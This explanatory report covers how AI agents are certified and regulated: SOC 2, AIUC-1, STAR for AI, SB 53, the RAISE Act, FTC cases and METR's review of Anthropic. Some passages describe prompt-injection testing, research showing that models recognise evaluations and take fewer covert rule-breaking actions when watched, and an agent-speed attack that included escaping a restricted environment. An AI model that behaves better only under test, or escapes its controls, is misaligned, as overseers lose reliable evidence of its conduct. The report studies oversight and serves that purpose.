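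The AICPA's main check is peer review, in which accountants from another firm examine a sample of a firm's work. The AICPA says the sample must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. But a copied report can look sensible when read on its own. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they may need to compare several, often about five, if they see signs of elevated risk (the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*).

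This should help a lot. If a firm used the same report for half its clients, a reviewer who read one file would have nothing to compare it with, but one who read five at random would see at least two copies 81% of the time. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor. However, these checks don't cover firms that never enrol in peer review, and firms that do enrol normally hire their own reviewer.

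A certification programme for AI agents could require auditors to send it every report, as FIDO requires of its laboratories. It could then use software to search the reports for repeated test results within minutes, without waiting for a leak, and the reports could stay confidential.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Comparing reports catches careless copying but doesn't change who pays the auditor. The best evidence on how that payment affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do for SOC 2.

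The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
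- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had wrongly passed at least 52% of the plants. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Each reading looked normal on its own, but as with the Delve drafts, the pattern was obvious to anyone who compared many reports.

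Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing the auditors' incentives, not just from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from honest readings.

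### From chimneys to software

Companies chose their own auditors under the old Gujarat system, as they do for SOC 2, and Gujarat's experience is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt an audit. It doesn't show that SOC 2 reports are as unreliable as Gujarat's were. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible auditors, although the AICPA has an obvious interest in saying so.

Repeat checks should work well for many security controls. A second auditor can pick 20 laptops at random and see whether they are encrypted, or ask employees whether they took the training that the report describes. Such checks would catch an auditor who invented results or never looked. Judgements, such as whether a company's risk assessment is adequate, are harder to check because two competent auditors may disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they might learn to give the most common answer instead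 of the one they believed.

Safety tests of AI agents fall in between. A second tester can send the purchasing agent new forged invoices and count how many it pays, but the count varies by chance. If the agent pays 2% of forgeries, a test of 500 will find 10 on average, and any count from about 4 to 16 would be normal. A programme should therefore not cut an auditor's pay over one modest difference, but it could act if the auditor's counts were consistently lower than the second tester's.

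The effect on the plants may carry over to SOC 2 less well than the effect on the auditors. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that exceeded the pollution limit, so honest readings gave plants a reason to clean up. An honest SOC 2 report gives a software company a similar reason only if buyers read it and refuse to buy when it shows problems. The plants also couldn't opt out of audits, but a software company that dislikes randomly assigned auditors can look for an easier scheme. Large buyers could prevent this by accepting reports only from schemes that assign the auditors.

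Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, which the US defence programme did not have. An agent programme could choose auditors at random from those it had accredited for a particular kind of agent. If it couldn't afford all of Gujarat's reforms, the experiment wouldn't show which mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. The higher fee alone might have improved the measurements. Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, but by then the auditors had also had a year to get used to the repeat checks, so any further improvement could have come from either.

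A new certification programme could test whether repeat checks are enough to keep auditors honest while developers still choose and pay them. With 400 agents to certify, it could assign auditors at random to half and let the developers of the other half choose their own. It could then order repeat checks for half of each group and compare the four groups of 100.

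## Certification programmes for AI agents: AIUC-1 and STAR for AI

SOC 2 reports don't normally cover what an AI agent does. AIUC-1, a standard that appeared in 2025, is meant to fill this gap by testing the agent itself. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes security in online services, runs a broader programme called STAR for AI, in which a company can file a self-assessment or add an outside audit.

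### One agent from scope to certificate

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Under AIUC-1, the developer provides evidence of the configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools, the limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and the log of its tool calls. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its intended scope.

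In this example, developers may choose whether to include human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control. The purchasing company from the first section might therefore earn a certificate for an agent that pays large invoices without asking anyone, as long as the agent stays within its limits.

Sigman (2026) says in *What is AIUC-1?* that most organisations need four to eight weeks to get a certificate. He is a manager at Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised.

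1. The company decides which agent to certify, typically starting with the one that could do the most harm.
2. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard, and help it fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in its working environment. The scenarios test for invented facts, data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.
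4. An auditor judges all the evidence against the standard.

Sensiba, another of the authorised audit firms, says in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* that the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. It adds that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs rather than only read policies.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC tests the agent again every quarter. The standard requires third-party tests of tool calls at least every three months, according to a copy on the compliance website myctrl.tools (*Third-party testing of tool calls*), and sets the same interval for tests for invented facts (*Third-party testing for hallucinations*). AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added a set for voice agents.

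This is closer surveillance than OpenID, Wi-Fi or FIDO products get.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data the assessment covers. (AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, so it could presumably add one to its own standard.) The vendor also chooses its auditor, as with SOC 2. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, whereas outside bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

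Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the safety area requires adversarial testing. Both can be right if some safety requirements call for tests and others only for documents. A buyer would have to read the report to learn which kind of evidence supports a particular claim.

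If AIUC's staff help with the gaps by advising the purchasing company on how to block prompt injection, and then test the result, they are partly assessing their own advice. They may also design the defences and the attacks from the same ideas, and so miss the same things in both.

### Certificates, auditors and the accountants' partnership

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, was the first company to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. In May 2026, Fieldguide announced that its agents for accountants and auditors had passed an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). KPMG then became the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability. In November, the finance-software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified (Bramwell, 2026).

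So many companies claim to be first in a category they chose themselves that the announcements reveal little about how many have tried to get certified. The announcements also tend to overstate what certification shows. Fieldguide wrote that the certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in demanding audit work. A certificate supports only the narrower claim that a particular configuration met the requirements and did well enough in the tests on certain dates.

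Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. Sensiba (2026) moved from provisional to full accreditation in November, and BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operational controls for the scheme. Having more auditors should make audits easier to book, but it will also make it easier for vendors to shop around for a lenient auditor.

In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2, partnered with AIUC. The partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

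The combination makes sense for buyers, who need to know that the purchasing company protects their bank details and that its agent resists forged invoices. It also brings in licensed accountants, whose work is subject to the AICPA's peer review. But the Delve affair was about SOC 2 reports, so the accountants' involvement does not guarantee that anyone did the tests. AIUC's own quarterly attacks on the agent would be harder to fake with a template.

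### What happens to an agent that fails

According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no grace period or procedure for fixing a failure, and companies should ask their auditor about both in advance. Mindgard says only that failing a quarterly test puts a company's certification at risk. If the purchasing company earned a certificate in January and failed a test in April, its customers couldn't tell from the published rules whether it would lose the certificate at once, get time to fix the problem, or keep the certificate until the following January.

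The announcements from AIUC's auditors and certified companies mention no refusals, failed retests or withdrawals. There may have been few, because the programme is young and a company that gets help with its gaps and repairs its agent before the final audit has little reason to fail. Such repairs are good for safety if they work, but they make a high pass rate almost meaningless. Mindgard recommends that companies test continuously so that they "fail privately" before the official test.

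AIUC runs the tests, so it must already know the results. For each certified version, it could also publish the number of attempts, the share of attacks that succeeded and the date of the latest quarterly test. For now, Zeltser tells buyers to ask vendors for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### The link to insurance

AIUC's founders see insurance as the reason to trust their certificate. Co-founder Rune Kvist said in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a podcast from Orrick, the law firm that helped develop the standard, that the company puts a certificate and an insurance product between an agent's developer and its customers. When AIUC raised its first $15 million, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the price and availability of insurance depend on the audit results, which is intended to give developers of safer agents better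 terms. ElevenLabs bought the first policy.

In principle, this rewards careful developers even if their customers can't judge safety for themselves. It also gives whoever pays for failures a reason to look for them beforehand. An insurer that would have to pay $2 million if an agent paid forged invoices has a much stronger reason to test the agent properly than an auditor who only collects a fee.

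AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that rating agencies did not bear the losses, whereas AIUC would suffer if certified agents failed.

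How much AIUC would suffer depends on its contract with the insurer. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns a commission, while a partner pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, an established insurer, as one such partner. AIUC's commission may include a bonus when claims are low.

As an invented example, suppose a developer pays AIUC $50,000 for certification and $100,000 a year for an insurance policy. AIUC earns a 15% commission on the policy and a further 5% if claims stay low. If AIUC certifies an unsafe agent that then causes a $2 million loss, its insurance partner covers the loss. AIUC loses a $5,000 bonus but keeps $65,000 in fees and commission. It would have earned nothing by turning the developer away, so on this client alone it has a financial reason to be lenient.

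The calculation changes if the bonus depends on all of AIUC's policies together. With 100 similar clients, one large claim could cost AIUC $500,000 in bonuses. A run of bad claims could also lead the partner to raise its prices or withdraw, which would leave AIUC without a policy to sell. So the founders' argument has some force, but more against widespread leniency than against leniency towards one important client, especially if the losses would take years to appear.

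The partner insurer has the strongest financial reason to want strict tests. It could insist on seeing the full results before each policy begins, or pay someone else to repeat a sample of the tests, as Gujarat's regulator did with pollution readings.

Insurance is also optional. If a developer takes the certificate but declines the policy, AIUC collects a fee and has no exposure to that developer's failures. Even an insured agent can do harm that never becomes a claim, because nobody notices it, the policy excludes it, or the people harmed can't prove the cause. AIUC could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many certified agents are insured and what claims have resulted, along with the same figures for any uncertified agents that it or its partners insure.

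### STAR for AI: a public questionnaire, with or without an auditor

STAR for AI builds on the Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) older register for cloud services. A company starts by completing a long questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, which asks how its AI service implements the CSA's security controls. The CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the options.

| Listing | Who checks the answers | What the company needs |
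|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Nobody outside the company | A completed questionnaire |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | Software that scores the answers | A questionnaire that passes |
| Level 2 | Software, plus an outside audit | A questionnaire that passes, and an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report |

Level 1 is a self-declaration in a public register, much like OpenID's but without test logs. Automatic scoring may catch missing or vague answers, but it can't distinguish a true description of a safeguard from an invented one because it uses only the questionnaire. A company that copied fluent answers from a compliance vendor could score higher than an honest company that admitted to a gap.

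The outside audit at Level 2 does not necessarily cover the agent's behaviour either. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI work. When the CSA opened Level 2 in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire, according to the CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The CSA called this an "initial version", meant to meet an immediate need while the industry developed better ways to assess AI. It has since added the other routes, listed in its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. None of them requires a tester to attack the agent.

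The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer-service software company, were the first to reach Level 2. Its staff had earlier named Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk as companies that had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the register. Posting such a certificate isn't the same as reaching Level 2, but a hurried buyer might confuse the two.

The register lets a reader check some things without asking the vendor. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *Conversational AI* (2025), the entry for a company of that name, gives the date the company joined, the version of the ordinary cloud questionnaire it used and the date it last filed or renewed its answers. The questions allow "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with space for an explanation. A customer can compare these answers with what a salesperson said, and a former employee can spot a lie. A buyer can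 also see if an entry is a year old. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), a guide issued in October 2026, includes instructions for keeping a listing current.

Companies in the register that hold AIUC-1 certificates can now also display AIUC's mark there, according to SecurityBrief UK. Buyers can therefore find both kinds of claim in one place. The CSA helped develop AIUC-1, so its recognition of the mark isn't an independent endorsement.

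For the purchasing agent, a STAR entry could show that the company says it restricts access to customers' payment data. At Level 2, it could also show that an auditor has examined how the company manages security or AI. An AIUC-1 certificate would mean that somebody had also tried to make the agent misuse its payment tool.

### Tests of protocols, identity and payments

A conformance suite for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools and data, sends messages to a client or server and checks the form of the replies. The July 28, 2026 version of the protocol changed much of what such a suite has to check. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers no longer keep track of sessions, a discovery step replaces the opening handshake, and the client now sends information about itself with every request. A server that passed under the previous version would need new tests.

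Such tests suit self-certification but, like those at a plugfest, they don't check whether an agent behaves safely, so a correctly formatted payment to a criminal would still pass.

In 2026 the FIDO Alliance set up working groups on agent authentication and payments. Standards in this area could let a bank confirm that an agent acts for a particular customer and that the customer approved a payment, which would stop an impostor from spending the customer's money. The genuine agent could still be fooled. If a customer had authorised it to pay any supplier up to $10,000, a forged invoice for $9,000 would fall within that permission.

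Such standards could still make false safety claims easier to expose. A signed record of what the customer authorised and what the agent did would help settle who was at fault for a bad payment. AIUC recommends keeping similar records of agents' actions, and warns against relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not match how it reached its decision.

### What 5,000 clean tests can show

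AIUC's library has more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, according to Mindgard. Even if the purchasing agent had no failures in 5,000 tests, and the tests were independent and representative of the attacks it will face, it could still fail in use.

Let q be the agent's true failure rate. The chance that it passes all 5,000 tests is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, we can set this chance to 5%:

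(1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006

At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million tasks. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To show that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

A few failures raise the upper limit on the true failure rate. With 5 failures in 5,000 tests, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.21%. A certificate should therefore list the number of tests and failures, not just a pass.

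If every test is an attack, the agent fails 600 times per million attacks, not per million invoices. If one invoice in every thousand is forged, a million invoices in ordinary use would contain 1,000 forgeries, and the agent would pay at most about 0.6 of them on average. That is reassuring as long as criminals keep using forgeries like those in the test.

An agent that takes many steps is more likely to fail at least once. If the tests cover single steps and a purchase takes 50 of them, a 0.06% failure rate per step gives about a 3% chance of at least one failure per purchase (1 − 0.9994⁵⁰).

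### Why agent tests are seldom independent or representative

The calculation treats every scenario as independent evidence. Mindgard explains that the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack. A tester can put the same malicious instruction in a customer's message or in a document that the agent retrieves, or translate it into another language. The variants are worth including because an agent may resist one and obey another. But an agent that resists one will probably resist many of the others for the same reason.

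In the extreme case, 5,000 tests could consist of 50 attacks in 100 versions each, with the agent either passing or failing all 100 versions of an attack. The tester would then have only 50 independent results, and a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, almost a hundred times the original limit. Real tests fall between this case and full independence. With a correlation of just 0.1 between versions of the same attack, the 5,000 tests are equivalent to about 460 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.65%.

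Repairs weaken the evidence further. Suppose the agent fails 20 scenarios, its developer fixes the failures, and the agent then passes all 5,000. The second result can't be treated as a new test because the developer already knew the questions, like the health-record company accused of typing 16 drug codes into its software. AIUC adds scenarios to the library every quarter, which helps. The tester should report results on the new scenarios separately, since they are the best guide to how the agent performs in unfamiliar situations.

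The scenarios also have to resemble the agent's work. Mindgard notes that an agent that talks to customers and one that runs code face very different attacks, so only part of a general library may be relevant to either. The purchasing agent might pass thousands of tests about harmful language but face few forged invoices. If 100 of the 5,000 tests involved forgeries, customers could conclude from a perfect score only that the agent probably pays fewer than 3% of forged invoices.

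Real attackers keep trying methods until one works and then reuse it, rather than drawing methods at random from a library. The AAIF describes an investigation that reconstructed about 17,600 actions by an attacker over four and a half days, including an escape from a restricted environment and a search for passwords and keys. It concluded that agents can link small weaknesses at machine speed. Short, separate tests could make each weakness look minor and fail to show what the weaknesses allow in combination. Mindgard says that assessments typically also include human attackers. They can try such combinations, but far fewer than software can.

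Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The models recognised tests of agents more reliably than tests of chatbots, which is a problem for agent certification.

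Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they weren't. Seth and Sankarapu raised the same concern in 2026.

Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 5,000 results are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises from 0.06% to 0.3%. If it recognises nearly all the tests, a larger test won't help much. AIUC reduces the problem by testing agents in their working environment. Hiding the forgeries among a customer's genuine invoices would reduce it further.

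### What a change does to a certificate

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular agent is properly controlled, because that also depends on the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, memory and surroundings.

AIUC's list of changes that should trigger a new assessment is therefore long. It includes a new model or safety setting, new prompts or data sources, new tools, higher transaction limits, different customers and new threats. For the purchasing agent, some of these changes would require far more work than others:

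| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | Almost any behaviour could change | All tests of behaviour |
| Shorter instructions, to save money | The agent may stop checking unusual invoices | Forgeries, prompt injection and a sample of ordinary tasks |
| A new tool for bank transfers | Payments may bypass the old spending limit | Tool permissions, limits and logs |
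| A higher spending limit | Each mistake can cost more | Limits and human approval |

AIUC generally prefers targeted tests to a full reassessment after a change, if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is sensible for a change to a spending limit in ordinary software. It's harder to show that a change to a model's instructions has no other effects, because telling an agent to write shorter emails might also make it ask fewer questions about a suspicious supplier. Testers should therefore repeat a random sample of the other tests after any change to the model or its instructions.

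That advice was for banks and other financial institutions. For AIUC-1, Schellman, Zeltser and Mindgard describe retests at fixed intervals. If the purchasing company releases a new version every week, AIUC would test about one version in 13. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next test would be six or seven weeks away on average. In that time, an agent that handled 200,000 invoices a week, one in a thousand of them forged, would receive about 1,300 forged invoices. If the model's supplier changes the model without announcing it, as apparently happened with GPT-4o in 2026, the company may not know it has anything to report.

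Much of the testing is automatic, so AIUC could run a smaller set of attacks on every release and suspend the certificate if the agent did clearly worse than before. These tests would need a steady supply of new scenarios, because the developer would soon learn the old ones. They would also produce false alarms. An agent that normally pays 2% of forgeries would pay an average of 4 in a test of 200, but about once in 20 tests it would pay 8 or more by chance. AIUC could run a second test to confirm the problem before suspending the certificate.

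Buyers need to know which version of an agent a certificate covers. AIUC recommends that a financial institution's record of an assessment include the exact configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open problems, and the changes that would require reassessment. It also suggests marking each system as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If AIUC published the same details for its own certificates, a customer could see if a vendor had tested its agent in March with one model and was now selling it with another.

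## Developers' own safety statements and the law on false ones

Few AI agents have an AIUC-1 certificate, so most customers depend on what developers publish about their own products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the public could learn, as of December 31, 2025, about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

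The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and documented it for three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex). Only four agents had their own system card, which is a developer's report on a product's risks and tests. Some other developers published a report on the underlying model but not on the agent.

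Developers cited security standards such as SOC 2 more often than safety frameworks. Only 5 agents had no documented compliance standard, while 10 had no safety framework. HubSpot stated that the firm PacketLabs had run a penetration test but did not publish the method or results, which made even this specific claim hard to use.

These counts measure disclosure, so a developer that published nothing may still have tested its agent thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive replies. They also left out specialised products, so they would not have included the purchasing agent from the first section. Some developers have probably published more since.

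Laws against false statements do little about silence, so California and New York have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish something.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

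A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much third parties were involved. A developer could truthfully state that no outsider had examined its model and still comply.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company could therefore be liable for a careless claim it sincerely believed, whereas the False Claims Act requires at least recklessness.

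The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law would not apply if the purchasing company lied about forged invoices and its customers lost $100 million. The company probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer anyway, because it builds its agent on someone else's model.

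Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This should help the attorney general later compare a public statement with what the company knew at the time.

An earlier version of the law was stricter. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a duty to publish risk assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. The state now receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead.

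New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York will also have a new office that can write detailed rules. If that office specifies what a framework must contain, outsiders will find it easier to tell when a developer has broken its own.

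Both laws could face federal challenges. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The EU's two routes

The EU AI Act combines self-declaration with outside assessment. For most of the uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, the provider checks its own compliance (a procedure called internal control) and signs a declaration. A provider of biometric systems needs an outside assessor unless it has followed official European standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through whatever assessment the product already needs. An agent that buys supplies and pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, so its developer would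 need neither a declaration nor an outside assessment under these rules.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information to an assessor or a national authority. A developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% for misleading the European Commission.

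### Who decides what a framework means

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's own framework then required extra safeguards in case the model pursued unintended goals, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

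The accusation did not establish a violation. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and only the attorney general can bring the case. There is no public sign that the attorney general has brought any case under SB 53. A company that writes its own promises benefits from making them vague, because it can then more easily argue that a mistaken reading was reasonable.

A developer can also weaken a promise before breaking it. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse a retreat from its commitments to pause development and to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers. The index is itself based on what companies disclose. According to eWeek's *No Major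 AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies from public documents and survey answers, without auditing any of them.

### Deception cases about AI products

Deception law applies to companies of any size, and to claims about everyday matters such as invoices as well as catastrophic risks. The closest precedent for a false claim that an AI agent meets a standard is the FTC's case against accessiBe. The company claimed that its AI-powered plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard that helps people with disabilities use the web. The FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and that accessiBe had passed off paid reviews as independent opinions. In 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence.

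The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and a claim without one is unsubstantiated. The agency could therefore ask the purchasing company for the tests behind its statement about forged invoices. If there were none, the statement would be deceptive even if the agent happened to be safe. A lack of tests is far easier to prove than the agent's true failure rate.

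The FTC took this approach with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. Workado had claimed that its software could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the software was only 53% accurate in an independent test on general text. Like many of the companies in the earlier privacy cases, Workado paid no fine, but it had to stop making unsupported claims.

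Workado was easy to catch because it had published a number. Developers of the most capable models seldom publish comparable figures about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has tried to check one of the companies' more precise claims.

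### METR checks Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

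In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

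"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true whether the factor is 1.3 or 1.97, and a reader of the public report could not tell which was closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

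On the same day, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth in the main benchmark score at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

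The range is too wide for anyone to prove from the benchmarks alone that the August statement was false. METR also had two more months of data than Anthropic did in August, and growth in test scores isn't quite the same as the speed of research. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect such a statement. The Future of Life Institute's advice to use numerical thresholds is sound, but a threshold helps only if people can measure precisely enough to tell which side of it a company is on.

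In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, thought the evidence showed that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

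METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The review covered Anthropic's records more than its products because METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

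METR accepted free computing tokens from Anthropic but no payment, so it had no audit fee to lose, unlike the accountants in the Delve affair. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can remove confidential information from them.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

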